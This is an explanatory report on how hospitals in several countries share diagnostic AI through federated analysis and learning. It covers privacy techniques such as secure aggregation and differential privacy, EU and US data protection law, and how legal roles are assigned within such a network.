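# Cross-border medical AI networks: data governance, liability and interoperability

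## What a cross-border diagnostic network is and what passes between its members

A cross-border diagnostic network is a group of hospitals and other bodies in several countries that share diagnostic knowledge under common rules. This knowledge can be a count of patients with a certain finding, a computer model that reads scans, or an opinion on one patient's images. The network's members are the hospitals and institutes that hold patient records. They mostly keep those records in-house and exchange something derived from them, whereas in older research collaborations every hospital sent copies of its records to one centre. A coordinator runs the central server and combines what the members send.

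Hospitals do this because they are short of data. One hospital seldom sees enough patients, or a varied enough mix of them, to train a model that also works on another hospital's scanners and population, and privacy law makes it difficult to pool data. *Development and Design of FLKit* (Pirmani, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), which presents an introductory toolkit for such projects, describes pooled data as "practically out of reach" for many research applications under European and American law.

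Hospitals seem to benefit from training models together without pooling their records. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 articles containing 8,149 performance comparisons. Models trained this way were more accurate than single-hospital models in 83% of comparisons. Models trained on pooled records did better than both hospitals' unpooled efforts in 78% of comparisons on accuracy and on the Dice score, which measures how far the outline a model draws overlaps with a reference outline. They did better in only 51% of comparisons on how reliably a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Where both approaches scored above 0.80, the review's threshold for clinical usefulness, the median gap between them was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

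A hypothetical network has four hospitals, one each in Germany, Finland, the United States and India. They want a model that finds lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers, on chest CT scans. A research institute in Germany coordinates the network and holds no patient records of its own. Once training ends, a software company packages the shared model with a viewer and instructions for use, and supplies it to hospitals, including the four that trained it.

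### Five things that can cross between hospitals

Hospitals can exchange patient records, answers to queries, model updates, one patient's data for a diagnosis elsewhere, or a finished model. They share patient records either by sending copies, which is the older practice, or by allowing remote access. If a Finnish hospital sent its CT files to Germany, the recipient would get the images and the text that scanners write into each file, which commonly includes the patient's name, date of birth and scan date. The Finnish hospital could remove that text first, but the recipient could still open, copy and combine the files.

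Remote access is a milder way to share the same records, because outsiders work on them without taking a copy. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, announced in July 2026 that its international data network, Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect, had eight members in seven countries, including hospitals in Brazil, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Members first de-identify their records by removing details that point to a person. Mayo Clinic Platform, the division that runs the network, calls the arrangement "Data Behind Glass" and says that the records never leave the member's own computing environment and that customers never see identifiable data. These terms do not rule out a customer examining individual de-identified records from abroad. This matters because data protection law can treat remote access as a transfer, even if no file moves.

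In federated analysis, a researcher writes a program, each institution runs it on its own machines, and the researcher receives only totals or summary estimates. The main example is the community around OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an open research collaboration, and its European relative EHDEN, the European Health Data & Evidence Network. Each institution converts its records into a common data model, an agreed structure and vocabulary, so that the same program runs everywhere. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* (Blacketer, Schuemie and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institutions also suppress very small counts, commonly those below five, because a count of two or three may point to recognisable people. If the invented coordinator asked how many patients under 30 had a nodule and the Finnish hospital found three,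 the hospital would withhold the number.

This pattern has the greatest reach. Blacketer and colleagues counted 210 data sources in 30 countries on 1 September 2024, with a median of 457,664 people in each. The EHDEN Foundation's *A federated network of data partners* gives a current figure of more than 100 partners in over 25 countries, covering 291 million patients. The counts of sources and partners are not directly comparable because one partner may hold several sources. The Charité hospital in Berlin, for example, has three on the 2024 list. More than 60 partners have signed a framework agreement to speed up the legal negotiations before a study. OHDSI (2026) reports a further network of 42 data sources from 31 organisations, which share summary profiles of their databases so that researchers can judge whether a study is feasible before running it.

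In federated learning, each member trains a model on its own records and sends a coordinator the resulting changes to the model's numerical settings, called model updates. The coordinator usually sees each member's update, while the members see only the combined model. Scans stay within the hospital, but an attacker can sometimes infer parts of the training data from the updates.

*Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a cross-border case in which centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht jointly trained a model that outlines the organs radiotherapy should spare in children with abdominal tumours. Firewalls blocked a direct connection to the server in Utrecht, so Heidelberg uploaded its model settings to SURFdrive, a cloud storage service. A program in Utrecht fetched them and passed them to the server, and the combined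 model went back by the same route. A contract that covered only the two hospitals would have left out the storage service through which every update passed.

In remote inference, a hospital sends a single patient's data to a model hosted elsewhere and receives a finding. Germany's publicly funded Open Medical Inference project is building such connections. *Democratizing AI in Healthcare with Open Medical Inference (OMI)* (Pelka, Sigle and Werner, 2026) describes hospital software that forwards patient data through a gateway to an AI service and receives the result. The service's operator handles the scan itself, at least during processing. The project connects German institutions, and its developers place routine clinical use outside its scope, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it illustrates cross-border care. A hospital can also send the scan to a specialist abroad, who will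 often want earlier images and the patient's history, and so receives more data than a nodule model would.

Finally, one member can send a finished model to another that holds the patients' data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes how Guo and colleagues took models from Stanford Medicine to Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. With further training on local records, the models quickly matched the best local performance. Stanford did not need to see any Toronto records. The receiving hospital gets the model's parameters, which may retain traces of the patients whose records were used to train it.

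A working network will combine several of these exchanges. The hypothetical coordinator would begin with a federated analysis, asking each hospital how many suitable scans it has. Training would follow through the exchange of model updates. The company would then deliver the finished model, and a hospital without the hardware to run it could send scans to the company's server instead. Both the recipient (the research institute, the company or a hospital) and the information it receives change from step to step. A legal review has to examine each flow separately, because describing a network as "federated" resolves few of the legal questions.

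### One round of federated averaging

A diagnostic imaging model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an image into a finding. Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model makes fewer mistakes on scans where radiologists have already marked the nodules. Federated averaging is the standard way to combine the resulting model updates.

A round begins when the coordinator sends the same current model to every member. Each hospital trains it on its own scans for a fixed period and arrives at slightly different parameters, because its patients and scanners differ. It returns those parameters to the coordinator together with the number of scans it used. The coordinator then takes a weighted mean, in which a hospital with more scans counts for more:

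new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here n is a hospital's number of scans, w is the parameter value it reached in training, and k is the number of hospitals. The table shows the calculation for one parameter in the invented network.

| Member | Scans | Share of all scans | Value after local training | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
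| Finland | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| United States | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| India | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

The coordinator does the same for every other parameter, often millions of them, and sends out the results as the starting point of the next round. The cycle repeats until the model converges, meaning that further rounds hardly change it (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*). Some systems transmit the change in each parameter instead of its new value. If the round had begun at 0.52, the German hospital would report −0.02 and the Indian hospital +0.38. The weighted mean of all four changes would be +0.03, which again gives 0.55.

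A simple average of the four values would be 0.60. The difference comes mainly from the Indian hospital's value, which is furthest from the others but has only a tenth of the weight. Perhaps that hospital uses older scanners or treats more patients with lungs scarred by tuberculosis. Whatever the cause, the shared model suits the German and American patients better, and it may work least well at the Indian hospital, which contributed the least data.

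Other weights are possible. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on kidney cancer slides by Hosseini and colleagues, who added a fairness term to the averaging. Accuracy at the institution with the smallest data set rose from 75.3% to 83.5%, and average accuracy rose from 82.1% under a standard method to 86.7%. One experiment on a public data set cannot show that fairness never lowers average accuracy, but it suggests that the members should agree on the weights themselves rather than accept a software default.

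A variant called swarm learning has no coordinator, and the members' servers merge their updates directly with one another. This removes the one body that sees every update, but that body is also the obvious candidate to keep records and answer questions when something goes wrong.

### The legal vocabulary

In EU law, personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a chest CT with a name on it. If the hospital replaces the name with a code and keeps the key separately, the scan becomes pseudonymised. It remains personal data for the hospital, which can still identify the patient. Data protection law does not cover anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A table showing that 640 of 4,000 patients had nodules would normally count as anonymous. Model updates and finished models are harder to classify.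 The American term "de-identified", which Mayo Clinic uses, follows a separate legal test and does not mean the same as "anonymous" in Europe.

Under EU law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. A processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions, as a cloud company does when it stores a hospital's scans. Two or more bodies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. The hypothetical German hospital is clearly a controller for its own patients' records. The role of the research institute that coordinates the training depends on how much it decides.

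Six bodies of law matter most for the four invented hospitals:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Union, permits the use of health data only on listed grounds, and restricts transfers to other countries.
- In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors when they handle identifiable patient information.
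- India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital personal data in general, health records among them.
- The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, gives patients access to their electronic records across the Union and creates national health data access bodies to grant permits for secondary use, such as research or training AI.
- Medical device law, which in the EU chiefly means the Medical Device Regulation, obliges the manufacturer of diagnostic software to show that it is safe and effective.
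- The EU AI Act, as Fröhlich, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, summarise it, classes healthcare AI as high-risk and adds requirements for transparency, accountability and risk management.

### How much of this is in real use

Federated analysis is an established tool. The European Medicines Agency uses it to obtain evidence from health records through the DARWIN EU network. *Trends in prescription opioid use in Europe*, one of the network's studies, drew on databases in seven countries. Federated learning has a far larger research literature but has been used much less in practice.

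*Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Ting and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 studies and found that 5.2% of them, about 32, involved real-life application. Most writers quote this figure, and papers published in 2026 still repeat it, but it is out of date because the search ended in August 2023. Shi and colleagues searched up to August 2026, for cancer imaging only, and included 68 studies. Six of these (8.8%) trained a model across separate institutions in a real distributed environment. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites another count, which found real-world deployment in ten of 107 healthcare studies (9.3%).

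The reviews cover different fields and count different things, so these figures are weak evidence of a rise from 5% to 9%. A model that hospitals trained over a real network may also never have informed a patient's care. Definitions can change the result substantially. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reports that nine of 22 studies (40.9%) used real multi-site data, a weaker condition than deployment.

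Most of the remaining studies simulate the network by dividing data already held in one place into portions and treating each portion as a hospital. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it requires no contract, firewall change or ethics approval in a second country. A simulation also leaves out many of the faults and delays of a live network, which limits what can be concluded from the encouraging comparisons that Diniz and colleagues collected. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a six-level scale to distinguish simulated from real federation. Levels 0 to 2 range from a single hospital's model to simulations on centralised data from several sites. Real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their own data and exchange updates, and level 5 would be continuous training inside live clinical systems.

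The size of an installed network can be misleading in the same way. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its software in all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* notes that RACOON's published federated training ran at only six of them, on 582 lung CT scans. FeTS, a project on outlining brain tumours, is the large exception, with training across 71 sites on 6,314 cases. Fröhlich and colleagues report that those sites were on six continents, so distance and numbers alone do not rule out a network like the invented one. But FeTS was a research study, and cross-border efforts are typically smaller, such as the two centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht, or the nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries described in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026).

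Santos and Keane attribute the gap between simulation and real federation largely to governance and hospital networks, and only in small part to algorithms. The time projects spend on paperwork supports this view. Fröhlich and colleagues estimate that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements for research on patient-level data in Europe can easily take one to two years, and partners often still have to negotiate costs, intellectual property and liability after that.

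## Deciding whether what leaves the hospital is personal data

Before a network can assign responsibilities or send anything abroad, it has to decide whether data protection law covers each item that leaves a hospital. In the hypothetical nodule network, a coded CT scan is personal data for the hospital that sends it, and usually for the recipient too. A count of several hundred patients is normally anonymous. The members should treat a single hospital's model update as personal data unless they can show otherwise. The finished shared model may be anonymous, but somebody has to test whether it is and document the result.

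Whether an item is personal data depends partly on who holds it, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in a case about a failed bank.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU authority that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in June 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the resolution. Several shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

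The Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), reports three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not need to analyse each comment further. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, so the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

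The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the same reasoning applies easily to a hospital. A coded scan remains personal data for the Finnish hospital, which keeps the key. But the same file may be anonymous data for a research institute in Germany that has no key, no realistic way to obtain one and no other means of identifying the patient. The hospital must still name the institute as a recipient in the information it gives patients.

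The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, but LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the parties then withdrew it. No court therefore decided whether the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands, so hospitals have a principle but no example of how a court would apply it.

### The regulators' test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a method for applying the principle in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026. The text may still change following the public consultation, which closed on 30 October.

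The first step in the method is to ask whether the information relates to a natural person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If either answer is no, the information is anonymous. Information can relate to somebody through its content, purpose or effect. A chest CT relates to the patient by its content. A scanner's calibration log would ordinarily relate to nobody, but it would relate to a technician if the hospital used it to judge that technician's work. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which can be done without a name.

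The EDPB asks both questions from the position of each body that is meant to receive anonymous data. If the recipient works on a controller's behalf, the EDPB uses the controller's position instead. A cloud company that stores coded scans for the German hospital therefore holds personal data, even if it could never identify a patient itself. The EDPB judges an independent recipient by that recipient's own means of identifying people. Its example is a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to a research institute, which chooses its own purposes and never returns the data.

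The hypothetical institute doesn't fit that example well, because it coordinates a project that the hospitals helped to design and might return a coded scan to ask about an odd finding. The EDPB also considers where the data may go next. If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the scans to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the scans are personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the institute as well.

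For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. That likelihood depends on cost, time, available technology and legal prohibitions. The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, and it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. A promise by all network members never to re-identify patients is therefore useful only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, which is one reason it recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

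Three criteria then test the data themselves:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can join a record to other information about the same person. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, notes that a probable match counts as well as a certain one.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. It must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data under test. A conclusion that follows from general knowledge does not count.

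Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria, but failing one means further analysis is needed, because an isolated record may still not identify anyone. An assessor can ask whether any method of identification exists, or whether each recipient could realistically identify someone. The first question is simpler and more cautious, and the EDPB suggests that controllers may start with it and consider the recipients if they find a problem.

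### Coded scans and counts

A chest CT is so detailed that practically every scan is unique, so it fails No Record Isolation even after the hospital has removed all the text from the file. Scans can also be linked. Patients with nodules return for follow-up scans, sometimes at another hospital, and somebody with a later image could match the ribs, spine and old scars. The institute might still show that it has no access to comparable images, but that argument is much weaker if the German hospital can open the Finnish scans, because that hospital may have treated some of the same people.

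The EDPB treats a data set that mixes personal and anonymous data as personal data throughout, unless the holder handles the two parts separately. One identifiable patient can therefore be enough to make the whole set personal data. The network cannot rely on the average risk of re-identification across 4,000 patients if a few of them could be identified by their very unusual anatomy.

Aggregate counts are usually not personal data. "640 of 4,000 patients had nodules" singles out nobody, and someone who knows that a neighbour was scanned can infer almost nothing from it about the neighbour's result. Suppressing counts below five, a common practice, removes the most obvious risks, but two others remain.

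The first arises when everybody in a group shares a result. If the Finnish hospital scanned 12 patients under 30 and all 12 had a nodule, the count is well above the threshold, but anyone who knows that a particular 27-year-old was among them learns that this patient had one. The EDPB gives the example of a staff survey in which nobody scored the company above three out of five, so the manager knows that every member of the team is critical.

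Repeated queries create the other risk. One query might return 640 patients with nodules, and the same query excluding people born on a certain day might return 639. Each number is harmless on its own, but the difference reveals that exactly one patient born on that day has nodules. A network that answers queries automatically has to check each new query against those it has already answered.

Data protection law applies to producing the count even when the count itself is anonymous. The EDPB regards anonymisation as a use of personal data that needs a legal basis, and hospitals must tell patients about it. The same reasoning applies to local training, whether or not the resulting update is personal data.

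### What a model update can reveal

*The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Marine Jacquemin, 2026) discusses the risk that the model updates hospitals exchange during training leak patient data. Researchers have found traces of training data both in these updates and in the outputs of models. The risk is greatest with small data sets and rare diseases, because individual patients are easier to single out when there are few others.

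Membership inference is one of two kinds of attack that matter here. An attacker who already knows something about a patient, perhaps from another scan, tries to find out whether the patient's records were used to train the model. Models often fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, and the attacker looks for this difference. The harm depends on how the hospital chose the records. Learning that a patient is in a set of all chest CTs reveals only that they had a scan, but if the set was limited to confirmed lung cancers, it reveals their diagnosis.

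In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover part of the training data itself, such as an approximate image. An update calculated from one or two scans in a single step can reveal a lot about them. When a hospital trains on thousands of scans over many steps, their effects mix together and recovery becomes much harder. Success rates vary so much with these settings that a figure from one study is a poor guide to the risk in another network, so the members need to test their own model under their own training schedule.

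The coordinator is better placed than the members to carry out either attack, because it sees the individual updates and knows the model each one started from. Jacquemin reports that recent reviewers expect local models and updates to often remain personal data, but are much less certain about the combined model. That seems the right starting assumption for the four hospitals. The institute could rebut it by showing that every relevant recipient is very unlikely to identify anyone, and two technical defences can help.

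### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds the updates together.

The table below uses the parameter from the earlier federated averaging example, where the four weighted contributions add up to 0.55. Each hospital's mask is the total of the random numbers it adds or subtracts.

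| Member | True contribution | Mask | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.20 | +9.64 | 9.84 |
| Finland | 0.08 | +2.70 | 2.78 |
| United States | 0.18 | +0.50 | 0.68 |
| India | 0.09 | −12.84 | −12.75 |
| Sum | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The coordinator can use the sum, but it cannot learn anything about the Indian patients from the figure of −12.75. Real systems draw the masks so that every masked value is equally likely, and they have a procedure for hospitals that lose their connection mid-round. The method requires extra computing time and messages but loses almost no accuracy, because the masks cancel out completely in the sum.

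The protection that secure aggregation gives depends on how many members are honest. If the German, Finnish and American hospitals pooled what they knew, they could subtract their own contributions from the sum and obtain the Indian hospital's. In a network of two, such as the one between Heidelberg and Utrecht, each centre can do this alone, so secure aggregation would hide their updates from an outside coordinator but not from each other. It also prevents the coordinator from checking individual updates for deliberate corruption.

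Masking also does not protect the combined model, which is the same as it would have been without masks and still contains any traces of patients.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one patient from a published result, including a combined model. The hospital caps the influence of each patient on the calculation and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two versions of the data that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other does not. For any possible set of results:

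probability with the patient ≤ e^ε × probability without the patient + δ

The same limit holds if the two versions are swapped. The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. The number δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure.

This translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Take the set of results that would lead an attacker to declare that the patient was in the training data. If the patient was there, the probability of such a result is the attacker's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

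true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The next table gives the highest possible detection rates when δ is negligible.

| ε | Maximum detection at 1% false positives | Maximum detection at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 30% |

At ε = 8, the formula multiplies 1% by about 2,981, which gives a limit far above 100%. Real attacks may perform much worse than this limit allows, but the network could no longer cite the guarantee as proof. Stating that a model "uses differential privacy" therefore gives almost no information without the value of ε.

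Even ε = 1 leaves some risk. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people whose scans were in the German training set and 1,000 whose scans were not. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker wrongly names ten people as being in the set and correctly names at most 27. Nearly everyone in the set goes unidentified, but up to 73% of the names on the attacker's list could be right, compared with 50% for random guesses.

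Differential privacy relies on a comparison that closely resembles one of the EDPB's tests. The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on a person's records by producing the data once with those records and once without them. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about the wider population. A small ε is therefore good evidence for No Inference, although the EDPB sets no value of ε that would make a model anonymous.

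Differential privacy makes results less accurate. For a count, the usual method at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This hardly affects a count of 640 patients with nodules, but it makes a count of three nearly worthless. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 14. Each further release weakens the protection. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 10 for 100 training rounds at ε = 0.1, though more careful accounting gives a lower total.

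During training, privacy protection reduces accuracy most for small hospitals and unusual patients. One patient can move an average over the Indian hospital's 1,000 scans four times as far as an average over Germany's 4,000, so the Indian hospital has to add four times as much noise for the same protection. The cap on each patient's influence also weakens rare patterns, because only a few patients contribute them. If lungs scarred by tuberculosis are uncommon in the network as a whole, the private model may learn them badly. The members should compare accuracy with and without the noise at each hospital, since an acceptable average across the network could hide these losses.

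Hospitals can add less noise to their updates if they also use secure aggregation. Without it, four hospitals that do not trust the coordinator with individual updates must each add enough noise to protect their own. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum, which the four portions of noise protect together. Each hospital can therefore add half as much, which also halves the noise in the sum. This calculation assumes that all four hospitals add their portion and that none reveals it.

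### When the finished model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about the training patients directly from it must be insignificant, as must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all means reasonably likely to be used, and authorities will expect documents on how the developer selected the data, trained the model and tested it against attacks.

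A diagnostic model does not become personal data by learning about disease in general. In the 2026 Guidelines, the EDPB describes a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. When the bank applies this pattern to a new applicant, the conclusion is personal data about the applicant but reveals nothing about the earlier borrowers. Similarly, a finding of "probable nodule" concerns the patient being examined. The network still has to determine whether the model also discloses something about the patients in the training set.

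Whether a model is personal data depends on its type and how people can access it. A model that generates patient histories, like the one Stanford sent to Toronto, could repeat more memorised data than a detector that only marks suspicious spots. A hospital that sends scans to the software company's server sees only the findings, whereas one that installs the model can also examine its parameters. The company might therefore reasonably conclude that the nodule model is anonymous for customers who use its server, but still need more evidence before distributing copies.

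### De-identification under HIPAA

HIPAA does not cover health information that the American hospital has de-identified, and the rules offer two routes to that result.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 types of identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, telephone and record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographical detail below the level of a state, and all parts of dates except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify somebody. Expert Determination is closer to European thinking. A person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small", and documents the methods and results.

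The two systems can classify the same scan differently. The American hospital could strip the text from a chest CT, attach a random code, keep the key to itself and satisfy Safe Harbor. HIPAA would then no longer restrict the file. If the German hospital took the same steps, it would still hold pseudonymised personal data, because it has the key. The uniqueness of the image matters a great deal under the EDPB's criteria but is not a separate item on the American checklist.

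Neither route was designed for model updates. Safe Harbor doesn't test whether parameters leak patient data, though a list of parameters may seem to pass without any work because it contains none of the obvious identifiers. An expert determination based on attack tests would be more informative, and the same tests could support the European assessment. A network that wants one standard for all four hospitals should apply the European one.

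### The proposal to redefine personal data

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Foley's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation impact on the GDPR's Definition of Personal Data* explains that the proposal would add three sentences to the definition. Information would not be personal for one body merely because another can identify the person. It would not be personal for a body that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that body merely because a potential later recipient could identify them. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data cease to be personal for certain recipients.

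Supporters regard this as a clarification. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a commentary published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that none of the wording is new and that it reflects the Court of Justice's case law. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, the International Center for Law & Economics wants the legal test to be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify somebody.

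In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS jointly urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement, they think it goes beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also object to letting the Commission decide what falls outside it.

Most of the Commission's proposed text resembles the SRB ruling, but the regulators have the stronger case on later recipients. Suppose the institute holds coded Finnish scans and is likely to pass them to the software company, which also maintains the Finnish hospital's patient system and can see names there. On the EDPB's reading of the ruling, the likely transfer makes the scans personal data for the institute. Under the Commission's wording, the company's ability to identify the patients would not be enough on its own to do so. This would be a substantive change, and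 it would matter most in networks, where data often pass through several organisations.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. Under the approach the Council was developing in April, set out in its explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the EDPB would issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying a person. The decision would therefore stay with independent authorities. Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found that the draft of 2 October still allowed coded data to count as non-personal for certain recipients, so the compromise does not restore the older view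 that they are personal for everybody. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The package also contains a disputed legal ground for training AI, which is separate from the definition.

The European Parliament has no position yet and expects to adopt one in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators hold very different views. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said in July that the reform should leave the definition of personal data unchanged. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. Stroebele Romero reports that they had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament votes.

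The existing definition, as interpreted in SRB, applies for now. The four hospitals do not need to wait for the outcome, because each would remain a controller of its own patients' records even under the Commission's version. The outcome matters more to the institute, which should record why it treats any item as anonymous so that it can revise those reasons if the law changes.

### Federated learning as a privacy technology

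Developers often present federated learning as a privacy-enhancing technology. The claim is well founded when the alternative is to pool records. Criminals who broke into a central archive of the four hospitals could take 10,000 chest CTs, whereas on the institute's server they would find updates and models, from which they could recover much less and only with effort. Jacquemin accepts that the method reduces this kind of exposure.

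She objects that the label overstates what the method provides. Federated learning alone sets no mathematical limit on leakage, and many of the assurances given for it depend on additions such as differential privacy. She cites a review suggesting that it may be sufficiently private for medical research only when combined with both differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques that includes secure aggregation. She also expects most GDPR duties to remain, including the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients.

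Jacquemin is convincing on these points. Keeping records in the hospital is a good security measure, but it does not settle whether what leaves is personal data. A network that uses neither secure aggregation nor noise should assume that its coordinator receives personal data, and a network with only two or three members should be cautious even if it uses masks.

Jacquemin also argues that a focus on identification overlooks harm to groups. If an anonymous result showed that nodules were unusually common in one district, an insurer could charge everybody there more, including people who were never scanned. Data protection law would offer them little help. This is a serious concern, and it gives an ethics committee reason to examine who may use the results and for what. But it has little bearing on whether the hospitals should train their model together or centrally, because pooled anonymous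 data would produce the same harm.

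## Assigning legal roles and writing the agreement between members

After deciding which items are personal data, a network must determine who is responsible for each use of them. The GDPR places most duties on controllers and fewer on processors, and it requires joint controllers to divide their duties transparently. In the hypothetical nodule network, the four hospitals and the research institute are probably joint controllers of the training. Each hospital is the sole controller when it uses the finished model on its own patients, and the cloud company that hosts the institute's server is a processor. The members cannot choose these roles by contract, because the roles depend on what each body actually does.

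### The tests in the GDPR

The GDPR defines controllers in Article 4(7), processors in Article 4(8) and joint controllers in Article 26. A body is a controller if, alone or with others, it "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Processing means any operation on the data, including storing, querying and deleting it.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) divide the means of processing into essential and non-essential. Only a controller may decide the essential means, which include whose data to use, which data, for how long and who gets access. A processor may choose non-essential means, such as the software or the details of security. In the invented network, the decision to train on every adult chest CT since 2018 belongs to a controller, but a processor may choose the server's operating system.

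Joint control can come from a common decision, or from separate decisions that complement each other so closely that the processing could not happen without both. A shared commercial benefit is not enough to establish joint control. A body that has no purpose of its own in the processing and is only paid a fee is a processor.

Two of the EDPB's examples resemble medical networks. In the first, several institutes contribute data to one institute's platform for a common project. They are joint controllers of the processing on that platform, and each is a separate controller of any processing it does elsewhere. In the second, a clinical trial, a hospital and a university that draft the protocol together may be joint controllers, but a hospital that accepts the university's protocol without helping to draft it is a processor.

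The trial example is hard to apply to a network that adds members. Suppose a fifth hospital joins the hypothetical network late and signs the existing protocol unchanged. By analogy with the trial, the hospital would be a processor, but it alone decided to open its patients' records to the project, and a regulator might well treat that decision as control. It is safer to make the hospital a joint controller and give it a vote on later changes to the protocol, so that its legal role matches its actual control.

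### The Court of Justice on joint control

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook for the visitor statistics, because it had set the parameters for its target audience. In *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018), a religious community was a joint controller of the data its members collected while preaching door to door, because it had organised the preaching, whether or not it had access to the data. The court set a limit in *Fashion ID* (2019), holding that an online shop that embedded Facebook's Like button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

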